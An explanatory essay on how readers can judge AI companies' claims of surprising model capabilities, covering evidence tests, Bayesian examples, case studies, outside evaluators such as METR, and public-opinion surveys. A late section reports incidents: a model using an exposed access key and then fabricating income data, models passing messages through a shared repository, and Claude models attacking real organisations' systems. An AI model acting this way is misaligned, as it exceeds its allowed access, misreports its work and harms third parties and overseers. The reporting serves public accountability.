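When a company reports an unexpected capability, readers can rarely test the model themselves or demand the company's records. They can still look at how the company made the claim, what it stood to gain, and how its earlier claims turned out. AI companies have exaggerated some surprises and played down others, so a reader who discounts every announcement will sometimes underestimate a model.

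### Six tests

A surprise claim is credible to the extent that somebody else could show it to be wrong. Readers can check for six things:

- The claim is precise. It names a task, a level of success and the conditions, so that readers know what would count against it.
- The company wrote down a forecast first. Without one, nobody can check whether the model really did better than the company expected.
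- The company compares the model with older and rival models on the same tasks and the same budget.
- Outsiders have had access to whatever the claim is about, which may be the model, its training data or the company's records.
- The company would lose something if the claim were false.
- When the company makes a mistake, it publishes a correction that readers of the original are likely to see.

Outside access is the most valuable of these because an evaluator with enough access can look up the forecast, run the comparison and find the mistakes.

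It can be hard to tell how much a company risks or gives up when it reports a surprising capability. An exaggerated launch post usually causes the company some embarrassment, while a false statement in a filing for a share sale can lead to lawsuits from investors. A company that withholds a model gives up sales, but it is unclear how much revenue Anthropic sacrificed with Mythos Preview, because it said it had never formally planned to make the model generally available.

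### Reasons to overstate and understate

Companies attract customers and the investors who pay for training by making their models sound impressive, and a model that surprised its makers sounds more impressive than one that met its target. Warnings about powerful models can also get executives a hearing with legislators, which is why critics accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. Employees have their own motive, since the person who announces a breakthrough gets some of the credit.

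Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about unexpected abilities. A dangerous ability can bring a model under stricter rules or delay its release until safeguards are ready. If the model later causes harm, plaintiffs can use the company's statements to show that it knew of the danger. Evidence of fast progress may help competitors copy the methods behind it.

Whether a company has more reason to publicize a surprising ability or to understate it depends on the ability. No safety framework restricts a model for proving theorems, so a company that finds its model good at mathematics has little reason to hide it. The reasons to understate are much stronger for automated AI research, because Anthropic's policy imposes new duties once AI doubles the company's rate of progress. Hacking skills attract customers who want to secure their software but also worry regulators.

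### How much a claim should change a reader's mind

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has some remarkable ability, and the company then announces that it does. How much the reader's estimate should rise depends on how likely the company would be to announce this if it were true and if it were false. Assume these probabilities are 90% and 50%, respectively.

In 1,000 such cases, the ability is real in 200, and the company announces it in 180 of them. The ability is absent in the other 800, and the company announces it in 400 of them. Since 180 of the 580 announcements are true, an announcement should raise the reader's belief that the ability is real from 20% to 31%.

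Suppose that an outside evaluator confirms the ability 90% of the time when it is real and 5% of the time when it is not. In the same 1,000 cases, the evaluator would confirm 180 correctly and 40 mistakenly. A confirmation would raise the reader's estimate of the chance that the ability is real from 20% to 82%.

The evaluator is more persuasive only because it makes fewer false claims. If the company announced every real ability instead of 90% of them, the reader's belief would still rise only to 33%. The table below extends the example to other kinds of evidence, always with an initial belief of 20%.

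| What the reader learns | How often this happens if the ability is real | How often if it is not | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company with reason to boast announces the ability | 90% | 50% | 31% |
| An independent evaluator confirms it | 90% | 5% | 82% |
| An evaluator confirms it from material the company selected | 90% | 30% | 43% |
| A company with reason to keep quiet announces it | 40% | 5% | 67% |
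| A company with reason to boast says nothing | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| A company with reason to keep quiet says nothing | 60% | 95% | 14% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why the company's incentives matter. An announcement that goes against the company's interest is much stronger evidence than a boast. A company's silence is reassuring only if it would have wanted to announce a surprise had it found one.

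A reader who hears both the company's claim and an independent evaluator's confirmation should be 89% confident that the claim is true, if the evaluator's errors are unrelated to the company's. These errors are often related, because evaluators depend on companies for data.

### Claims that shrank when people checked them

#### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The company said it would not release the full model at first because people might use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Many journalists left out that uncertainty in their headlines and called the model too dangerous to release.

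OpenAI's warning was imprecise, since it listed possible misuses without estimating how much easier GPT-2 would make them. The company handled the following months better, releasing larger versions in stages and working with outside researchers. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from several versions. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and a version half its size scored 6.72. Two Brown University graduates built a model the same size as the full GPT-2 with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. In November 2019, OpenAI released the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

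The warning was therefore too strong for this model, although the concern about machine-written text was reasonable. OpenAI lost little by being wrong, but it did publish the evidence that weakened its case.

The technical paper on GPT-2 contains a much better surprise claim, because it lets readers see what the surprise was and how modest the ability was. OpenAI's researchers wrote that the model's ability to translate from French surprised them because they had removed non-English pages from its training data. They then searched the data and found about 10 megabytes of French that had slipped through, about a five-hundredth of what earlier research on translation without paired examples had typically used. They also reported that the best system trained without paired examples translated far better than GPT-2.

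#### Google and Bengali

In April 2023, *60 Minutes* said that a Google AI program had adapted on its own after someone prompted it in Bengali, a language it "was not trained to know". James Manyika, a Google executive, said on the show that with very little prompting in Bengali, the model could now translate all of the language.

Within days, the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell pointed to Google's own paper on the model, PaLM, which listed Bengali as 0.026% of the training data. PaLM trained on 780 billion tokens, so that share came to about 200 million tokens of Bengali. A Google spokesman then defended a narrower claim, saying that PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but nobody had trained it to translate between them.

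The narrower claim may well be true, and it fits the weakest meaning of "unexpected", that the developer did not deliberately train for the ability. The broadcast claim that the model had not been trained on the language was false. The program's correspondent made that claim, but Google's executives were in the best position to correct it, and the program showed no correction from them. Mitchell could refute it quickly only because Google had published a breakdown of the training data, and companies now seldom publish that much detail.

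#### OpenAI and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogs more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation. His website listed a problem as open if he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Weil deleted the post.

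One expert could refute the claim quickly because it was precise. It failed because nobody at OpenAI had asked that expert first. Deleting the post removed the error but did not correct it for people who had already read it. It also obscured a smaller but real achievement, because finding an old solution under different terminology is difficult and useful.

Models have since done what Weil said GPT-5 had done, and more. Mills (2026) notes in *AI employees sound alarm* that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But the 2025 claim was still false, and a company that announces an ability a year early gives customers and regulators false information about the model they have.

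#### Mythos Preview's contributions to research

In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview internally, Anthropic employees made several claims that the model had independently delivered a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than it had first seemed or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, it was harder to say who deserved the credit once the company had reconstructed the sequence of events.

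Anthropic published this in the system card and warned that it had checked only positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had noticed. It corrected the card the next day because it had attributed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview and had not used the latest version of an outside group's findings.

This is good practice, but the result also suited the company. A model that made major discoveries on its own would have been closer to the threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic had to persuade readers that Mythos Preview was below that threshold. These smaller contributions were one of its four reasons. Its most direct evidence was the interviews with the researchers behind the model's gains, but this was also the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

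### How Anthropic understated its acceleration

In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

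METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public statement's "less than two". The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's estimate, but readers did not learn that the company might already have reached the threshold in its policy, which is a doubled rate. Anthropic had an incentive to understate the figure, but the understatement is weaker evidence of an intent to mislead because Anthropic itself gave METR the document that revealed the difference.

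METR (2026) had raised a related problem in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. METR considered a staff survey weak evidence because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had asked the questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence that the public could not see.

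METR also objected in May that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate AI research before fully automating it. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic had similarly thought dramatic acceleration unlikely unless a model could replace many senior researchers or had extreme specialized skills. Later evidence supports METR's objection. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, before its release, and thought it probably could not fully automate AI research. Six weeks later, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had probably roughly doubled.

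#### METR's estimate

That finding comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did the work. Between August 12 and October 29, METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

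Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Part of their evidence was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

The 95% confidence interval for that ratio was 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounted only for uncertainty in the models' scores. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR offered two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

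METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. By that estimate, if Anthropic's rate of progress doubled, it would have risen to about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI's help. METR called its estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about the figure.

The result exceeded some earlier outside expectations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Anthropic had already estimated a factor of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report. Outsiders were at a disadvantage because they could see only released models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only those models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump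 and that progress had otherwise continued at the old rate. Scores from unreleased models made that explanation much less plausible.

#### A check using public information

Cotra (2026) asks in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double overall progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

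The calculation treats progress as the product of computing power and better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast as usual to double the overall rate of progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If computing power matters as much as their labor, speeding up labor alone helps less, and labor must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because new ideas become harder to find as research advances.

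In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This matches Cotra's estimate of the speedup needed to double progress, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In April, Anthropic's staff reported a productivity gain of about four times, and the company estimated that doubling progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger. Because these estimates of the required gain differ so much, the polls are not enough to establish whether progress has doubled.

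#### The redactions

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa reports. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

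METR's finding is still stronger evidence than a statement from Anthropic alone, because METR chose its methods and reached its own conclusions. It is weaker than the independent confirmation in the worked example, because Anthropic supplied the data and could decline requests. News coverage also left out some of the uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported in a one-sentence summary that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention METR's wide range or the restriction to well-specified tasks.

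### Unreleased models and unnamed sources

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Axios based the story on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. They also said recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers.

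Some of this is supported on the record. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic disclosed an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release. METR's data also included scores for unreleased models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold models back even at a cost, and that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

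The rest is much harder to judge. "Far more powerful" doesn't specify a task or score, and the story doesn't compare the models with any forecast. Two dozen sources are better than one, but they aren't two dozen independent confirmations, because people at the same two companies may have heard the same rumors or seen the same demonstration. Their views may also differ from those of colleagues who did not speak to a reporter. Some want their companies to stop training new models, which gives them a reason to emphasize the danger.

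The anonymous employees may still be right. Employees can lose their jobs for revealing confidential information, and they may know things that the company's official statements leave out. The story is reasonable evidence that some staff are seriously worried and that unreleased models are ahead of public ones, but weak evidence of how far ahead those models are or whether they could ever be safe to release.

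### Publishing problems sooner

OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misalignment in September 2026. Pearl (2026) reports in *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* that the company promised to publish incidents soon after observing them, even if it had not yet explained or fixed the behavior. It first published six incidents from the previous six months. In one, a model could not get income data from a county website, tried an access key that someone had left exposed online, and then made up the numbers.

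The framework deals with models' conduct, so it would not require OpenAI to report an unexpected skill. It can still help readers judge claims about skills. In another incident, several models used an internal software repository as a message board. OpenAI pointed out that such communication can unintentionally make models more capable and that test results may no longer be independent. If a model can read the answer from another attempt at the same task, the success rate will overstate what the model can do by itself.

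Anthropic says it will regularly publish what it learns about its models' behavior and alignment beyond what is in its system cards, with clear criteria for what to report and when. It announced this while correcting an earlier report on cybersecurity tests in which several Claude models broke into other organizations' systems after a configuration error connected them to the real internet.

After searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic described three incidents in its first report, on July 30. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR's planned investigation, it found a set that its search had missed, before METR had seen the material. These transcripts led it to a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

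Anthropic also withdrew its explanation of the original incidents. In July, it had said that Claude attacked real targets, apparently because it believed they were part of a simulation, as the models had written in their reasoning. Later experiments cast doubt on this. When researchers edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 still usually attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

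Prompt reporting will produce more errors like this, and OpenAI's promise to publish before it has an explanation carries the same risk. Prompt reporting is probably still worthwhile if companies separate what happened from why they think it happened. Anthropic's account of the three July incidents held up much better than its interpretation of them. Slow reporting can be worse. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's disclosures, says that Anthropic overlooked an eleven-month gap in its classifiers and had to revise an earlier risk rating after discovering it.

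Dated forecasts would help readers judge claims of surprise more than either company's reporting plan would. Anthropic already makes some, since the data it showed METR included forecasts of a future model's results. Before training a model, a company could publish a cryptographic hash of its forecast, as Anthropic did with details of unfixed software flaws, and reveal the forecast when it releases the model. Competitors would learn nothing in the meantime, and readers could then check whether the model had exceeded the company's expectations.

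### Evaluators inside the companies

Both companies have also begun giving outsiders closer access. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

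The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's independence. Examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot end their access because it dislikes their findings. METR needs the cooperation of the companies it assesses, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

The rules also vary from one project to another, as three of METR's recent publications about Anthropic show.

| METR's work | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
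|---|---|---|
| Review of the August report's section on misalignment, October 20 | The company's internal version of the report | Veto publication or redact any part |
| Assessment of acceleration, November 5 | Internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | Redact non-public information, though METR could say that it had |
| Summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, November 9 | The model and some information from Anthropic | Review and edit METR's draft, with METR approving the final version |

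Readers need to know what a company removed from a review and how much it mattered, as well as what the company was allowed to remove. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions to the October review and that none of their conclusions changed. In the November review of the August report, Anthropic had no veto but removed most of the best evidence. METR disclosed what was removed and how much it mattered for both reviews.

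Redactions seem to be a bigger problem when evaluators study how a company makes progress. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies could escape control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. An assessment of research speed is more likely to contain methods that competitors could use.

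Delays also matter. METR made its observations about Mythos 5.2 on September 23, but they appeared nearly seven weeks later, with the system card on November 9. By then, METR had published its assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, which drew on much more internal information. OpenAI's right to request delays could cause similar problems if the company is already using a model internally, because the public would learn of a danger only after weeks of exposure to it.

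Companies could show the full evidence to a government body that keeps it confidential. Someone other than the evaluator could then check the conclusions without helping competitors. Zvi Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic's material. Anthropic's own oversight could also be stronger, since Mowshowitz notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not used it.

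### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators often rely on employees to explain what the data mean and mention what the company has left out. A dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about how freely employees can do this. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that on October 9 the company announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information.

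The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communication with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

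The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish a leak of sensitive information, even to an evaluator it trusts, and the researchers could have broken a rule while trying to do their jobs well. Employees cannot see all the evidence either, and if they conclude that speaking frankly with METR could get them fired, they will say less, whatever OpenAI intended. Evaluators would then learn of fewer surprises that the company has not already chosen to report, and more employees might go to reporters anonymously.

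OpenAI reached its agreements with METR and the three other groups about five weeks after the dismissals. The agreements give evaluators formal access, but their value depends partly on what employees are allowed to tell the evaluators. Anthropic's agreement with METR for the investigation of the Claude incidents explicitly allows employees to share confidential information. A similar public rule at OpenAI would protect employees better than a general assurance that they are free to raise concerns.

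## What surprise claims do to public trust

Most people who hear a surprise claim cannot check it, but they form an opinion anyway. Ingram's *Anthropic's new Mythos model* describes how commentators split into two camps after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. One camp was impressed or frightened. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, admired the company's decision to restrict the model. The other camp saw a marketing campaign. Jimmy Wales, the creator of Wikipedia, reposted alarmed comments from 1995 about SATAN, a tool for finding weaknesses in computer networks that never did the damage people had predicted. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, said on a podcast that there was no evidence yet of a significantly larger leap than in earlier releases.

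Officials acted while the claim was still in dispute. The US Treasury Secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called an emergency meeting with bankers, and banks and regulators in Canada and Britain held similar ones. They didn't need to be sure the claim was true, because an unnecessary meeting would do far less harm than a successful attack on a bank.

### Four opinions that surveys often merge

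A surprise claim can affect whether people believe the model has the claimed ability, how much they worry about AI, how much they trust the company, and whether they want government regulation. A survey question such as "Do you trust AI?" mixes several of these. Someone might say no because chatbots make mistakes, because they seem too powerful, or because their makers seem dishonest.

If a company announces that its new model can unexpectedly break into computers, readers who believe the claim will probably worry more and may want the government to test such models. They may also trust the company less for building something dangerous that it didn't understand. Readers who take the announcement for advertising will trust the company less too, but have no new reason to worry, so a fall in trust isn't enough to tell whether people believed the claim. Other readers may trust the company more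 for admitting the problem.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports survey data in which people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing it down or banning some uses. People who trusted the government to regulate AI tended to support regulation more, while those who trusted companies to develop it safely tended to support it less. These are correlations, so they do not prove that losing trust in a company makes people want more regulation.

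People can also think AI is capable without trusting the companies that make it. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 Americans that the polling company YouGov carried out in November and December 2025. Three quarters of respondents thought AI was at least as good as humans at research tasks. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% who trusted independent experts, and 71% wanted the government involved. Anthropic has an interest in the subject, but this result is unfavorable to AI companies.

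Trust in one company can also differ from trust in the industry. In May, six weeks after the Mythos announcement, Axios (2026) and the Harris Poll published a reputation ranking of the 100 most visible brands in America, in which Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th. The announcement therefore did not ruin Anthropic's reputation, but the ranking can't show whether it helped, because the company had also been in the news for refusing to let the US government use its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

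### Surveys before and after the Mythos announcement

Most of the good survey evidence is American, and question wording strongly affects the results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five random-sample surveys from 2026. In every one, more people viewed AI negatively than positively, but the sizes of the groups varied widely. When a survey offers a middle answer, many people choose it.

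Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, 9% thought the opposite, and 52% said it did equal amounts of both. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered no middle option, and 55% of its respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. A reader who treats 39% and 55% as a trend could mistake a difference between questionnaires for a sudden rise in fear.

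The most useful comparison comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which interviewed about 1,300 adults between February 17 and March 20, before the Mythos announcement, and again between June 16 and July 19. Because 1,241 people took part both times, the Center could measure changes in individuals' views. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years was 42% before the announcement and 39% after it. The 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 2.

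The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, which was also within the margin of error. The survey could detect large shifts, since it found a 12-point rise in opposition to new data centers in people's own areas. It included no questions about trust in AI companies or awareness of Mythos. People did not report hearing more about AI in the summer than in the winter, so many of them may not have noticed the announcement.

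The table compares these results with others that cover April 2026.

| Survey | Opinion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |
| Annenberg | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (February–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) |
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
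| Pew | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (May 2026) |
| Gallup | Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% (May 2026) |

The Pew figures come from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults with a margin of error of 1.8 points. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023 and has barely moved since. The jump followed the launch of ChatGPT, when millions of people first used a chatbot.

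Gallup found the clearest shift toward a negative view, but its two surveys were a year apart, and much of the increase may have come before the announcement. According to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), the share of Americans in Quinnipiac's polls who expected more harm than good from AI had already risen by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. Gallup's figure had also been 40% in 2023, so by May 2026 it had only returned to an earlier level.

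#### After the summer's incidents

Opinion did not clearly shift after July either, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Newcomer reports that in a YouGov survey the previous December, 77% of Americans were concerned that AI could be a "risk to humanity". In September, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac University Poll that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The lower figure is not evidence that concern fell, because the September question was about a narrower risk.

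In the same September poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In February, 59% told Pew that they had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, according to The Next Web (2026). The difference may not reflect a fall in trust, because people may distrust the leaders more than the companies, and the two pollsters offered different answer options.

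Support for safety rules was also high before any of these events. In a 2025 Gallup poll summarized by the advocacy group Public Citizen, 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Quinnipiac found in September 2026 that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. With support already this high, a surprise claim could not raise it much. It might still make people care more about the issue when they vote, which these questions don't measure.

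There is much less evidence from other countries. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that people in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed in 2025 were less concerned about AI than Americans were. Those interviews took place before Mythos Preview existed, so they provide a baseline but can't show how people reacted to it.

### Why a change over time does not identify its cause

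Even if worry had risen sharply in April, the Mythos announcement would have been only one possible reason. Americans were also hearing about job losses, electricity prices and the use of AI in war. Party politics changes opinions too. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of Democrats without confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI had risen by 20 points since 2024, while the share among Republicans had fallen by 9. The most obvious explanation for these shifts is the change of president.

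Opinion can also move in a direction that nobody would predict from the news. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports that 42% of Americans viewed AI favorably and 51% unfavorably in September, compared with 46% and 45% in early October. The Hugging Face attack is unlikely to explain this improvement.

A claim can affect public opinion even if the average stays flat, because people may move in opposite directions. If 5% of the public became more worried after the Mythos announcement and another 5% decided that the whole industry was exaggerating, the average would stay the same. Individual answers changed a good deal among the people Annenberg interviewed twice, though some of that is ordinary inconsistency in how people answer surveys.

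Comparing people who had heard of Mythos with people who had not would help only a little, because those who follow AI news closely probably differed from everyone else before April. To isolate the effect of a claim, researchers have to decide at random who reads it.

### Experiments on messages about AI risk

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest such experiments, which tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI does today. The three online experiments randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about problems such as bias and misinformation. Participants worried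 more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

This result weakens one common objection to dramatic warnings, but it is mostly about how much people worry. A person can worry more after reading a headline and also think less of the company quoted in it. The Mythos claim also combined something a model could already do with a harm that had not yet happened, so it doesn't exactly match either kind of headline.

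Other experiments suggest that a message can affect worry and support for regulation differently. In one with 1,200 Americans, a fearful message about catastrophic AI risk raised people's sense of the danger most, while a hopeful one increased support for regulation more. The hopeful message also made people think that regulation would work. An announcement that nobody understands what a model can do might frighten people without persuading them that the government could do anything about it.

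How much people already know may also matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard University about a book that predicts human extinction from AI. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 20% lowered them. The audience chose to attend and there was no comparison group, so the results are weak evidence about the general public. The pattern is still plausible, because newcomers have fewer existing opinions to weigh against a new argument.

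#### Who delivers the warning

The evidence on speakers is weaker. In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show how they felt about each part of a message. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack, and people no longer dismissed the future dangers as implausible. Most participants had not heard of the attack.

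The consultants did not assign the scripts at random, and they changed other parts of the message between the two rounds, including an open acknowledgment that AI risk sounds like science fiction. The comparison therefore does not establish that incidents persuade people whom executives cannot. Participants in the first round also supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so people may support rules even if a message fails to frighten them.

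*Data for Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment on how the source of a message about AI risk affects trust in AI. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each read a mock social media post about an AI risk, attributed to an AI system, scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media or a popular science commentator. They reported their trust in AI before and after reading it. The published description gives the design but no results. With about 106 people per source, the experiment could easily miss a small difference. In a separate experiment on AI's environmental effects, it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message, though neither of them was selling AI.

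None of these experiments tested how people react when a company says its own model surprised it, or when an outside evaluator confirms or disputes that claim.

### An experiment that would test surprise claims

Researchers could fairly easily run an experiment to test how claims of surprise affect public trust. Four groups would each read a different version of a short news article in which a company announces that its new model can find and exploit flaws in software. The versions would cover every combination of whether the company says it had not expected this ability and whether a government institute confirms it. A fifth group would read the institute's findings with no statement from the company, and a sixth would read about an unrelated product.

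Everyone would then answer separate questions about whether the model has the ability, how worried they are about AI, how much they trust the company and which rules they support. Each group would need roughly 1,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in an opinion that about half the public holds. The six groups would total about 9,600 people, slightly fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

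The researchers should probably invent the company, since many people already have opinions about Anthropic and OpenAI. A second experiment with real names could test how much those opinions matter.

To study the effect of repeated warnings, the researchers would have to contact the same people again months later. They would tell one randomly chosen group that the earlier claim had been exaggerated, tell another that engineers had fixed the flaws before anyone could use them, and tell a third nothing. All three groups would then read a new warning from the same company. If the group told of the exaggeration believed the new warning less than the others did, that would be direct evidence of warning fatigue.

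### The argument from warning fatigue

The idea of warning fatigue became popular after the Mythos announcement among people who take AI risk seriously. They argue that the public has a limited willingness to listen to warnings about AI. Visible harm from AI increases that willingness, while claims that people don't want to believe reduce it, and reduce it faster if they also seem to serve the speaker's interests or come with little evidence. On this view, Anthropic's polished launch was harmful even if everything in it was true, because many reasonable people took it for advertising and will be less willing to listen next time.

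Ingram compares AI companies that announce surprising capabilities to the boy who cried wolf, except that the companies also have a financial stake in what they warn about. He adds that people who tell the fable tend to forget its ending, in which the wolf comes and the villagers lose their sheep, even though they were right that the boy was a liar.

The argument combines two reactions, distrust and fatigue. People may discount a warning because the speaker profits from it, even the first time they hear one. Fatigue requires that earlier warnings make people respond less to later ones. In the previous section's example, a company's announcement raised a reader's belief in a new ability from 20% to 31%. If several disappointments convince the reader that the company would announce 80% of imaginary abilities instead of 50%, the next announcement, even if true, raises that belief from 20% to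 only 22%.

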